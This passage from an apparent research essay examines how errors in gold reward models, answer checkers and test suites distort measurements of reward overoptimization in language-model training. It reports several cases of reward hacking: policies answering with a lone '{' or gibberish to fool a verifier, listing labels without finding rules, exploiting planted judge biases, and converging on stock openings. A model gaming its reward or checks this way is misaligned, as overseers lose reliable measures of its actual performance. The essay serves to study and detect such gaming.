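This error can make overoptimization look smaller or larger than it is. If the gold and proxy models both learned that more detailed summaries are better, both may keep rewarding added detail even when readers find the summaries too detailed, and the gold curve won't show the decline in quality. But if an optimized policy adopts an unfamiliar style that readers like, the gold model may give it low scores and show a decline that isn't real.

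High accuracy on ordinary pairs can't rule out either problem. An experimenter would have to collect pairs of responses at several points along the curve and measure how often the gold reward model agrees with humans at each point. If agreement drops from 75% near the start to 55% near the end, the late part of the curve is weak evidence of human preferences.

### Scores without a fixed unit

The choice of scale for gold reward scores also affects the results. If an experimenter divides all the scores by one standard deviation, as Gao and colleagues did, the peak stays in the same place but its height changes. A raw gain of 1 becomes 2 when the standard deviation is 0.5, and 0.5 when it is 2. This makes it hard to compare the sizes of gains measured with different golds. The gap between proxy and gold also depends on the scale used for each.

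Scaling each prompt separately can also move the peak. Suppose that between n = 10 and n = 100, the gold gain rises from 1 to 2 on one prompt and falls from 2 to 0.5 on another. The average falls from 1.5 to 1.25. If the standard deviation of the scores is 1 on the first prompt and 4 on the second, dividing each prompt's gains by its own standard deviation makes the average rise from 0.75 to 1.06 instead. An experimenter can guard against this by computing the curve both ways and reporting the share of prompts on which the gold score fell, which doesn't depend on the scale.

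### A study of judges for creative writing

Several of these problems occurred in an October 2026 study by Raychev and colleagues, who discuss them at length. They studied generative reward models, which are language models that read two responses and write which one is better. Answer-Only judges write only the verdict, while Thinking judges write their reasoning first.

The gold was a Qwen3 Answer-Only judge with 32 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story had received more votes, and it was right on 79% of 1,000 held-out pairs. It then labeled about 21,800 pairs for the proxies, which were also Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two kinds of proxy differed in training as well as format, since the Answer-Only judges learned by supervised fine-tuning and the Thinking judges by reinforcement learning.

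The researchers trained policies with online DPO, in which the policy repeatedly writes two stories for a prompt and learns from the proxy's choice between them. They used the gold to compare stories from different stages of training and converted the results into Elo ratings. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons.

Thinking judges predicted the gold's labels more accurately than Answer-Only judges at every size, but they usually trained worse policies. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with an Answer-Only judge reached the higher peak. Its lead averaged 126 points across all eight, and in five of them the 95% interval for the lead was entirely above zero. Accuracy was also a poor guide to policy quality within a single judge's training. One Thinking judge trained a better policy after 250 steps, when it was 79.2% accurate, than after 300, when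 it was 82.3% accurate.

The study also found overoptimization. In one run with a Thinking judge, the policy's proxy rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. Larger judges helped even when they were already bigger than the policy. A 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at 1,488 with an Answer-Only judge of its own size and at 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. With a Thinking judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320. Gao and colleagues found that policy size had almost no effect on where the gold score peaked, but they measured KL divergence rather than training steps. Looser KL limits generally gave higher gold ratings, and the loosest of the five settings gave the highest.

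Elo ratings are an example of the problem of scale, because they depend on which policies are compared. A 4-billion-parameter policy with an Answer-Only judge of the same size peaked at 961 in one set of comparisons and 1,488 in another.

Raychev and colleagues are most concerned that the gold and the proxies share preferences inherited from their original models. On stories unlike its training data, a fine-tuned judge might revert to its base model's preferences. The Answer-Only gold and the Answer-Only proxies could then agree for reasons unrelated to the Reddit votes, and part of the measured advantage would come from that agreement. The researchers have not tested this, but they propose comparing the gold with the original 32-billion-parameter model on pairs of human stories and on pairs from early and late in policy training.

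Gold ratings were also high despite a flaw that most readers would notice. In one setting, 94% of the stories from an Answer-Only policy at its peak opened with the same line. A gold reward model that evaluates each pair separately can't penalize a policy for repeating itself across prompts.

The researchers also tried a second judge, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. It compared stories from the two kinds of policy on 40 prompts in each of two settings and preferred the Answer-Only story in 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%). Because the 95% interval runs from 42% to 63%, they call the result inconclusive, but it still casts some doubt on the gold. From the gold's ratings in those two settings, we would expect about 60 wins in 80, or about 50 if both leads were at the low end of their intervals. The second judge followed different instructions, which may explain part of the difference.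 It also came from the same model family as the gold, so it was a weak test of whether the result holds beyond Qwen3.

### What happens when the gold changes

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) used a second gold to check their study of labeling budgets, *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*. They trained a policy with DPO in three rounds, using a reward model called PairRM to label new response pairs in each round. PairRM also scored the results, so they added GPT-4 as an outside evaluator. They called a policy "hacked" if its PairRM score rose while its GPT-4 score fell.

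They wanted to know whether to spend more of the labeling budget early or late. The figures are win rates against GPT-4's own responses:

| Labels per round | PairRM as evaluator | GPT-4 as evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 19.06% | 12.05% |
| Constant | 19.57% | 13.11% |
| Decreasing | 19.41% | 13.49% |

The best strategy depended on the evaluator, but the top two differed by only 0.16 points under PairRM and 0.38 under GPT-4. Both evaluators ranked the increasing budget last. Yang and colleagues recommend the decreasing budget, which is reasonable, though its lead over the constant budget is not established. PairRM's win rates are also six to seven points higher than GPT-4's, possibly because the policies had adapted to PairRM or because PairRM gives higher win rates in general.

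Human raters have confirmed the basic pattern of overoptimization. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* reports a human evaluation in which ordinary PPO had improved the policy at 79 steps but made it much worse by 158, while the proxy reward kept rising. Policy quality held steady under worst-case optimization and kept improving under BSPO. This result and the experiment by Dubois and colleagues make it unlikely that turnovers are only an artifact of gold reward models.

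Rankings of training methods also stayed mostly the same when human raters replaced simulated ones. Dubois and colleagues ran several methods twice, once with simulated labels and raters and once with human labels and raters. Among the six models they trained, only one neighboring pair swapped ranks, giving a rank correlation of 0.94. Adding existing models such as GPT-4 raised the correlation to 0.98, but those models differed so much in quality that they were easy to rank.

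According to the simulated raters, PPO training on noisy simulated labels raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%. Human raters gave the best policy from this training a win rate of 43%, compared with 44% for the initial policy. A synthetic gold can therefore rank methods in nearly the right order and still show an improvement that human raters don't find.

### Whether the gold can be wrong at all

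Supporters of synthetic gold can reply that the gold is correct by definition within the experiment. Gao and colleagues define the true reward as the output of their gold model. Under that definition, the shared error S in the worked example is part of the true reward, and the correct figure is 0.75. Yang and colleagues also treat the gold's outputs as accurate within the synthetic setup, even after a policy has exploited them, but accept that the outputs would then diverge from human preferences.

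The reply works for claims about the experiment itself. If a fixed gold model's score peaks later with a larger proxy, then optimizing a better copy of that target did less damage, whether or not people agree with the gold model's scores. Whether the same would happen with human judgment as the target depends on how closely the gold model resembles people in the ways that matter, including how hard it is for a proxy to learn and how often its labels conflict.

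Transfer also depends on the mismatch between human labels and what people want, which the gold-trained design leaves out. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually grasping it.

Defining a reward model's scores as gold protects a study less from error when the study uses those scores to measure quality. The conclusion that one kind of judge trains better writers, for example, is a claim about writing, and the scores can be wrong about how good the writing is. Raychev and colleagues therefore limit their main result to the gold they used.

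## Errors introduced by answer checkers and tests

An answer checker can reject a correct response or accept a wrong one. Write a for a policy's true accuracy, R for the share of correct responses that the checker accepts (its recall), and F for the share of wrong responses that it accepts. The measured accuracy is then

a·R + (1 − a)·F = F + (R − F)·a.

If R is 90% and F is 2% along the whole curve, the measured accuracy is 2% + 0.88a. Every gain looks 12% smaller than it is, but the peak stays in the same place and the methods keep their order. Checker errors therefore change a curve's shape only if optimization changes the error rates, and they change a ranking only if the rates differ between methods. The factor of 0.88 is R − F, which Gupta and Joshi (2026) also use in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, to describe how fast a policy learns from a checker that makes random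 errors.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Suppose a solution to Beth's problem multiplies 4 by 24, then subtracts 90 for no reason and gets 6. The checker accepts it because 6 is the correct answer. This is an error if accuracy is meant to measure the ability to reason, but not if only the answer matters.

Correct answers with unsound reasoning can hide a decline in sound solutions. If accuracy rises from 50% to 60% while the share of correct answers with sound reasoning falls from 95% to 75%, sound solutions fall from 47.5% of the total to 45%, but the accuracy curve shows only improvement. A method that reached 55% accuracy with sound reasoning throughout would rank below the one that reached 60%.

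Unsound solutions seem to be rare before optimization. Brown and colleagues found six on GSM8K. Four of them came from problems that the policy solved less than a quarter of the time, although such problems supplied only 42 of the 102 solutions with a valid answer key. These counts are too small to establish that unsound solutions are more common on hard problems, but hard problems also leave the most room for optimization to raise the score.

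Training can make the problem much worse. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark on which a policy must find the rule behind some labeled examples. The checker tested only the labels, and policies trained against it learned to list the label of each example without finding a rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. The checker's score and a stricter score diverged from about step 250, so a curve based on the checker alone would not have shown the divergence. Arunkumar and colleagues' access rules avoid this because a program can also score the reasons, but few tasks allow that.

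### Correct answers in the wrong format

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, measured the opposite error, in which a checker rejects a correct answer. They collected 8,000 answers to problems from four mathematics training sets and used GPT-4o to decide which matched the reference answer. Human annotators checked 200 of these decisions and nearly always agreed. On answers from a strong 32-billion-parameter model, three popular rule-based checkers were right more than 99% of the time when they accepted an answer. But they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and as few as 78% on one of the harder sets. Such a checker can reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours".

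Checker recall was lower for stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers. This could produce a false turnover. If true accuracy rises from 70% to 75% while recall falls from 95% to 86%, measured accuracy falls from 66.5% to 64.5%.

A policy can instead appear to improve when it has only learned the expected format. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, trained a policy on GSM8K and counted a response as successful only if it was correct and put its answer in a box. Success rose from 30.2% to 64.7%, while the share of responses with a box rose from 42% to 98%. By these figures, 72% of the boxed answers were correct before training and 66% after. The answers boxed before training may have come from easier problems, but better formatting could account for the whole gain.

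Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten correct answers. Accuracies from studies that use different checkers are therefore hard to compare.

Format errors can also change how methods rank. Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with four sources of reward and scored the results once with rules and once with GPT-4o. In three of the runs, a small language model rechecked the answers that the rules had rejected.

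| Source of the training reward | Minerva Math, scored by rules | Minerva Math, scored by GPT-4o | Average of six benchmarks, rules | Average of six benchmarks, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 37.5% | 53.3% | 55.1% | 58.4% |
| Rules and an ordinary small model | 41.2% | 50.0% | 58.3% | 60.4% |
| Rules and the same model, fine-tuned to verify | 40.4% | 47.1% | 58.1% | 59.9% |
| Rules and another trained verifier | 43.0% | 52.2% | 57.8% | 60.0% |

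On Minerva Math, the policy trained with rules alone ranks last under one gold and first under the other. The benchmark has only 272 problems, so the gaps between policies under either gold could be chance. Averaged across benchmarks, the same policy ranks last under both golds, though by a smaller margin when GPT-4o does the scoring.

### Replacing the rules with a language model

A language model can recognize more formats, but it reintroduces the weaknesses of a learned score. The fine-tuned verifier in the table was better than the original small model at judging finished answers, with a precision of 0.73 against 0.68 and a recall of 0.62 against 0.49 on the answers that the rules had rejected. But it did worse in training. After about 450 updates, the reward it gave rose sharply while GPT-4o's did not, because the policy had learned to answer with a lone "{" or long gibberish. Benchmark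 accuracy then fell and training collapsed. This did not happen with the original model.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues then tried 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answers on several verifiers. One 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted 77.9% of the answers that merely claimed to have checked the result. On the main patterns, two verifiers that give a verdict without writing out their reasoning were wrong about 1% of the time or less. An experimenter who uses a model to recheck rejected answers should test it this way first, or the gold may share the proxy's weaknesses.

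### Incomplete tests

Test suites more often accept wrong programs than reject correct ones. Stroebl and colleagues used such suites as the proxy, but the gold can accept wrong programs too. Gupta and Joshi report that expanding HumanEval's tests 80-fold lowered measured success by up to 19.3% to 28.9%.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when such gaps conceal a decline. Let p be the share of responses that pass and q the share of passing responses that are wrong. True accuracy is p(1 − q), if every correct response passes. It falls during training whenever

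p · (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of increase of p).

For example, if the pass rate p rises from 60% to 80% while q, the share of passing programs that are wrong, rises from 10% to 40%, measured accuracy rises 20 points, but true accuracy falls from 54% to 48%. An increase in q can lead to further increases, because wrong programs contribute more to each update when they pass more often.

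This feedback occurs only if the policy trains on the faulty verdicts, either directly or through a proxy trained on the gold. An off-the-shelf proxy does not reward exploiting a gap in the gold's tests unless it happens to overrate the same programs. Even direct training does not always make the errors more frequent. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, leaky tests for MBPP inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly changed accuracy on held-out tasks, and wrong programs did not pass more often over 800 training steps.

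*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) offers a possible reason for the mixed results. The study trained a very small model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. When every problem had its own accepted wrong answer, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell from about 13% to 2.5%, and true accuracy reached 97.4%. When all the problems accepted the same wrong answer, that share was 16.0% and true accuracy was only 84.0%, although results varied widely between runs. Training discourages a mistake that passes on only one problem, because it gets no reward on the other 63, but reinforces a mistake that passes on all of them. The checker's error rate was the same in both cases, so that rate alone can't predict how far a curve will bend.

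Tests can reject correct programs too. Brown and colleagues found that on 35 of 122 CodeContests programming problems, the tests rejected at least one solution that the collection lists as correct. In SWE-bench Lite, a set of repairs to real software, 11.3% of problems had tests that could pass a program on one run and fail it on another. This randomness mostly lowers the curve and adds noise. But some CodeContests tests accept only one output when several are valid, so a policy that switches from the accepted output to another valid one will seem to get worse.

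### What a score of right or wrong costs

Even a perfect checker gives little information per problem. With accuracy a on N problems, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/N), or 2.2 points at 50% accuracy on 500 problems. Detecting a 2-point difference between two independent runs, with 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, takes a difference of 2.80 standard errors. The number of problems needed per run is

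2.80² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.02² ≈ 9,800.

Comparing the two runs problem by problem lowers this number, because much of the noise comes from problems that are easy or hard for both. Let D be the share of problems that exactly one run gets right and δ the difference in accuracy. The standard error of the difference is √((D − δ²)/N), and for δ = 2 points the requirement becomes:

| Problems that only one run gets right | Problems needed |
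|---|---|
| 50%, as for unrelated results at 50% accuracy | 9,800 |
| 20% | 3,900 |
| 10% | 2,000 |
| 4% | 780 |

Sampling many responses per problem also helps, because each problem then gets a success rate instead of a single right-or-wrong mark. If the difference between two methods' success rates has a standard deviation of 10 points across problems, and each rate is estimated precisely from enough responses, about 200 problems are enough. The best-of-n estimator from *WebGPT* can estimate these rates from a single pool of responses to each problem.

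Problems whose pooled answers are all right or all wrong also shrink the average difference between selection methods. If 60% of the problems are like this, a 5-point gain on the rest raises the average by only 2 points. In Brown and colleagues' GSM8K sample, the policy solved 84 of 128 problems at least three-quarters of the time, which leaves little room for improvement. A gold reward model would still give different scores to answers to such problems, though many of the differences would reflect style.

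Dropping the problems that the initial policy always solves is safe for best-of-n from a fixed pool but not for reinforcement learning, which can make the policy forget how to solve them. Gupta and Joshi report a case from training without answer keys in which three models together lost 21.6% of problems and learned 0.7%, while single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose.

### Gains that the proxy did not cause

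Reinforcement learning can raise accuracy even when the reward contains no information about correctness. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with several kinds of reward. The random reward was a coin flip. The wrong-label reward paid only for matching an incorrect answer that the model itself tended to give. The format reward paid for putting any answer in a box. These are the gains in percentage points, from a starting accuracy of 49.4% on MATH-500:

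| Reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | +29.1 | +15.3 |
| Wrong labels | +24.1 | +10.2 |
| Random | +21.4 | +10.2 |
| Format | +13.8 | +10.3 |

The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with wrong labels. Models from the Llama 3 and OLMo2 families mostly stayed about the same or got worse under random and wrong rewards.

Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the token's current probability, so a token at 50% can gain far more than one at 1%, and training amplifies whatever the model already does. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, without running it. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without, and the share with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. If those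 two accuracies stayed fixed, a rise to 90% would add about 8 points, and using code every time would add 11.5. More frequent code would therefore explain at most about half of the 21.4-point gain in accuracy.

Memorized problems may explain much of the rest. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly without seeing the whole question. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On a newer benchmark, neither model completed a single problem. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly damaged the model. *Spurious Rewards* also supports the memorization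 explanation, since the rewards other than correct answers changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data.

Part of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, against official and standardized results and found that most had underreported the untrained models' accuracy. Better prompts, answer extraction and sampling settings could have produced some of the gains without any training. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt.

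Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that contamination does not fully explain the gains from random rewards. They saw gains in Llama and QwQ models too, and calculated that the clipping bias is too weak to teach a model anything. But they tested mainly on MATH-500 and cite other researchers' experiments in which random rewards did not reliably help, so the cause of the gains remains unresolved.

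In an overoptimization experiment, these gains can hide damage from the proxy. Suppose a reward model raises Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 15 points. That is less than the 21.4 points that rewarding answers by coin flip would have gained, even though the curve looks healthy. Most of the spurious gains appeared within the first 50 steps, so a proxy that did harm from the start could still produce a rising curve that started to fall only after the unrelated gains ran out.

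Memorized answers can also distort rankings of mitigation methods. A KL penalty that limits a model's switch to memorized answers can look like a poor mitigation method because it forgoes gains that the proxy did not cause. To separate those gains from the proxy's effect, an experimenter can repeat each run with a random reward and test on problems written after the model's training. Best-of-n doesn't need the random-reward control, since choosing at random from a fixed pool leaves the expected accuracy unchanged.

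### What checkable tasks leave out

Exploits such as length, flattery and a confident tone may work less well in mathematics, where only the answer counts. Gupta and Joshi describe some evidence for this from an experiment that planted eight biases in a judge. Policies exploited six of the eight, after between 68 and 478 steps, and took longer to exploit those less connected with the task.

Other results show that learned proxies still reward style on reasoning tasks. The exploits differ from flattery but have as little to do with correctness. In another study from the same review, rephrasing a policy's responses removed 43% of the reward it had gained from training against a process reward model. Policies trained against a language model judge converged on stock openings, and in one case 94% of outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

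Exact gold may also miss an exploit. A policy can raise its proxy score by adding praise for the user to a correct solution, and its accuracy stays the same because the answer hasn't changed. If it adds the same praise to a summary, readers may like the summary less, and a gold score that tracks their judgment would fall. A flat accuracy curve for mathematics is therefore weak evidence that the same proxy would be safe for open-ended writing. No one seems to have tested this directly by optimizing one policy against one reward model on both mathematics and open-ended writing prompts and measuring how much of each proxy gain came from length and tone.

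The evidence also covers a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Results that depend on Qwen's familiarity with public benchmarks could therefore recur across studies without holding more generally.

### Auditing the gold

Defenders of exact gold can reply that people can check for all these errors. A person can work through Beth's problem, correct a wrong answer key or write the missing test. When people audit a reward model's score for a summary, however, they often disagree with each other.

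The training record alone can't show whether any passing responses are wrong. Moya and colleagues prove this by pointing out that the record would be identical either way. Someone therefore has to check the responses. In their experiments, outside labels on some of the responses were enough to reduce the number of wrong responses that passed and increase correctness.

The audit has to cover late responses as well as early ones. If 1% of passing programs are wrong, reading 300 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong program. Reading 300 from the initial policy and 300 from near the apparent peak would show whether the error rate had grown substantially. The auditor should also look for mistakes that recur across problems. When Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors, the true accuracy of the resulting policies differed by up to 38 points.

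Repairing weak tests can take little work. Gupta and Joshi describe a project in which inspecting 16 programs per task predicted where weak tests would reward wrong code, and fixing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the problem. But the new tests need checking too. In one audit, 61.9% of the repair tests written by language models were defective and rejected the reference solution. Only about half of the programs that passed the original MBPP tests but failed the extended ones were wrong.

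A careless audit can also make a good checker look bad. Cieślak and Łubiński measured how often a format checker scores a successful response above a failed one, counting ties as half. If a share q of the failures have the right format, even a perfect format checker gets only 1 − q/2. As the policy learned the format, q rose from 16% to 96%, and the perfect checker's result fell from 0.92 to 0.52. The auditor has to test the checker on badly formatted responses, even if the policy no longer produces any.

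Once the auditor fixes a checker that served only as gold, the experimenter can rescore the stored responses and redraw the whole curve without training anything. Mistakes in a reward model can't be corrected in isolation, because retraining it to fix one kind can change its scores on every other prompt.
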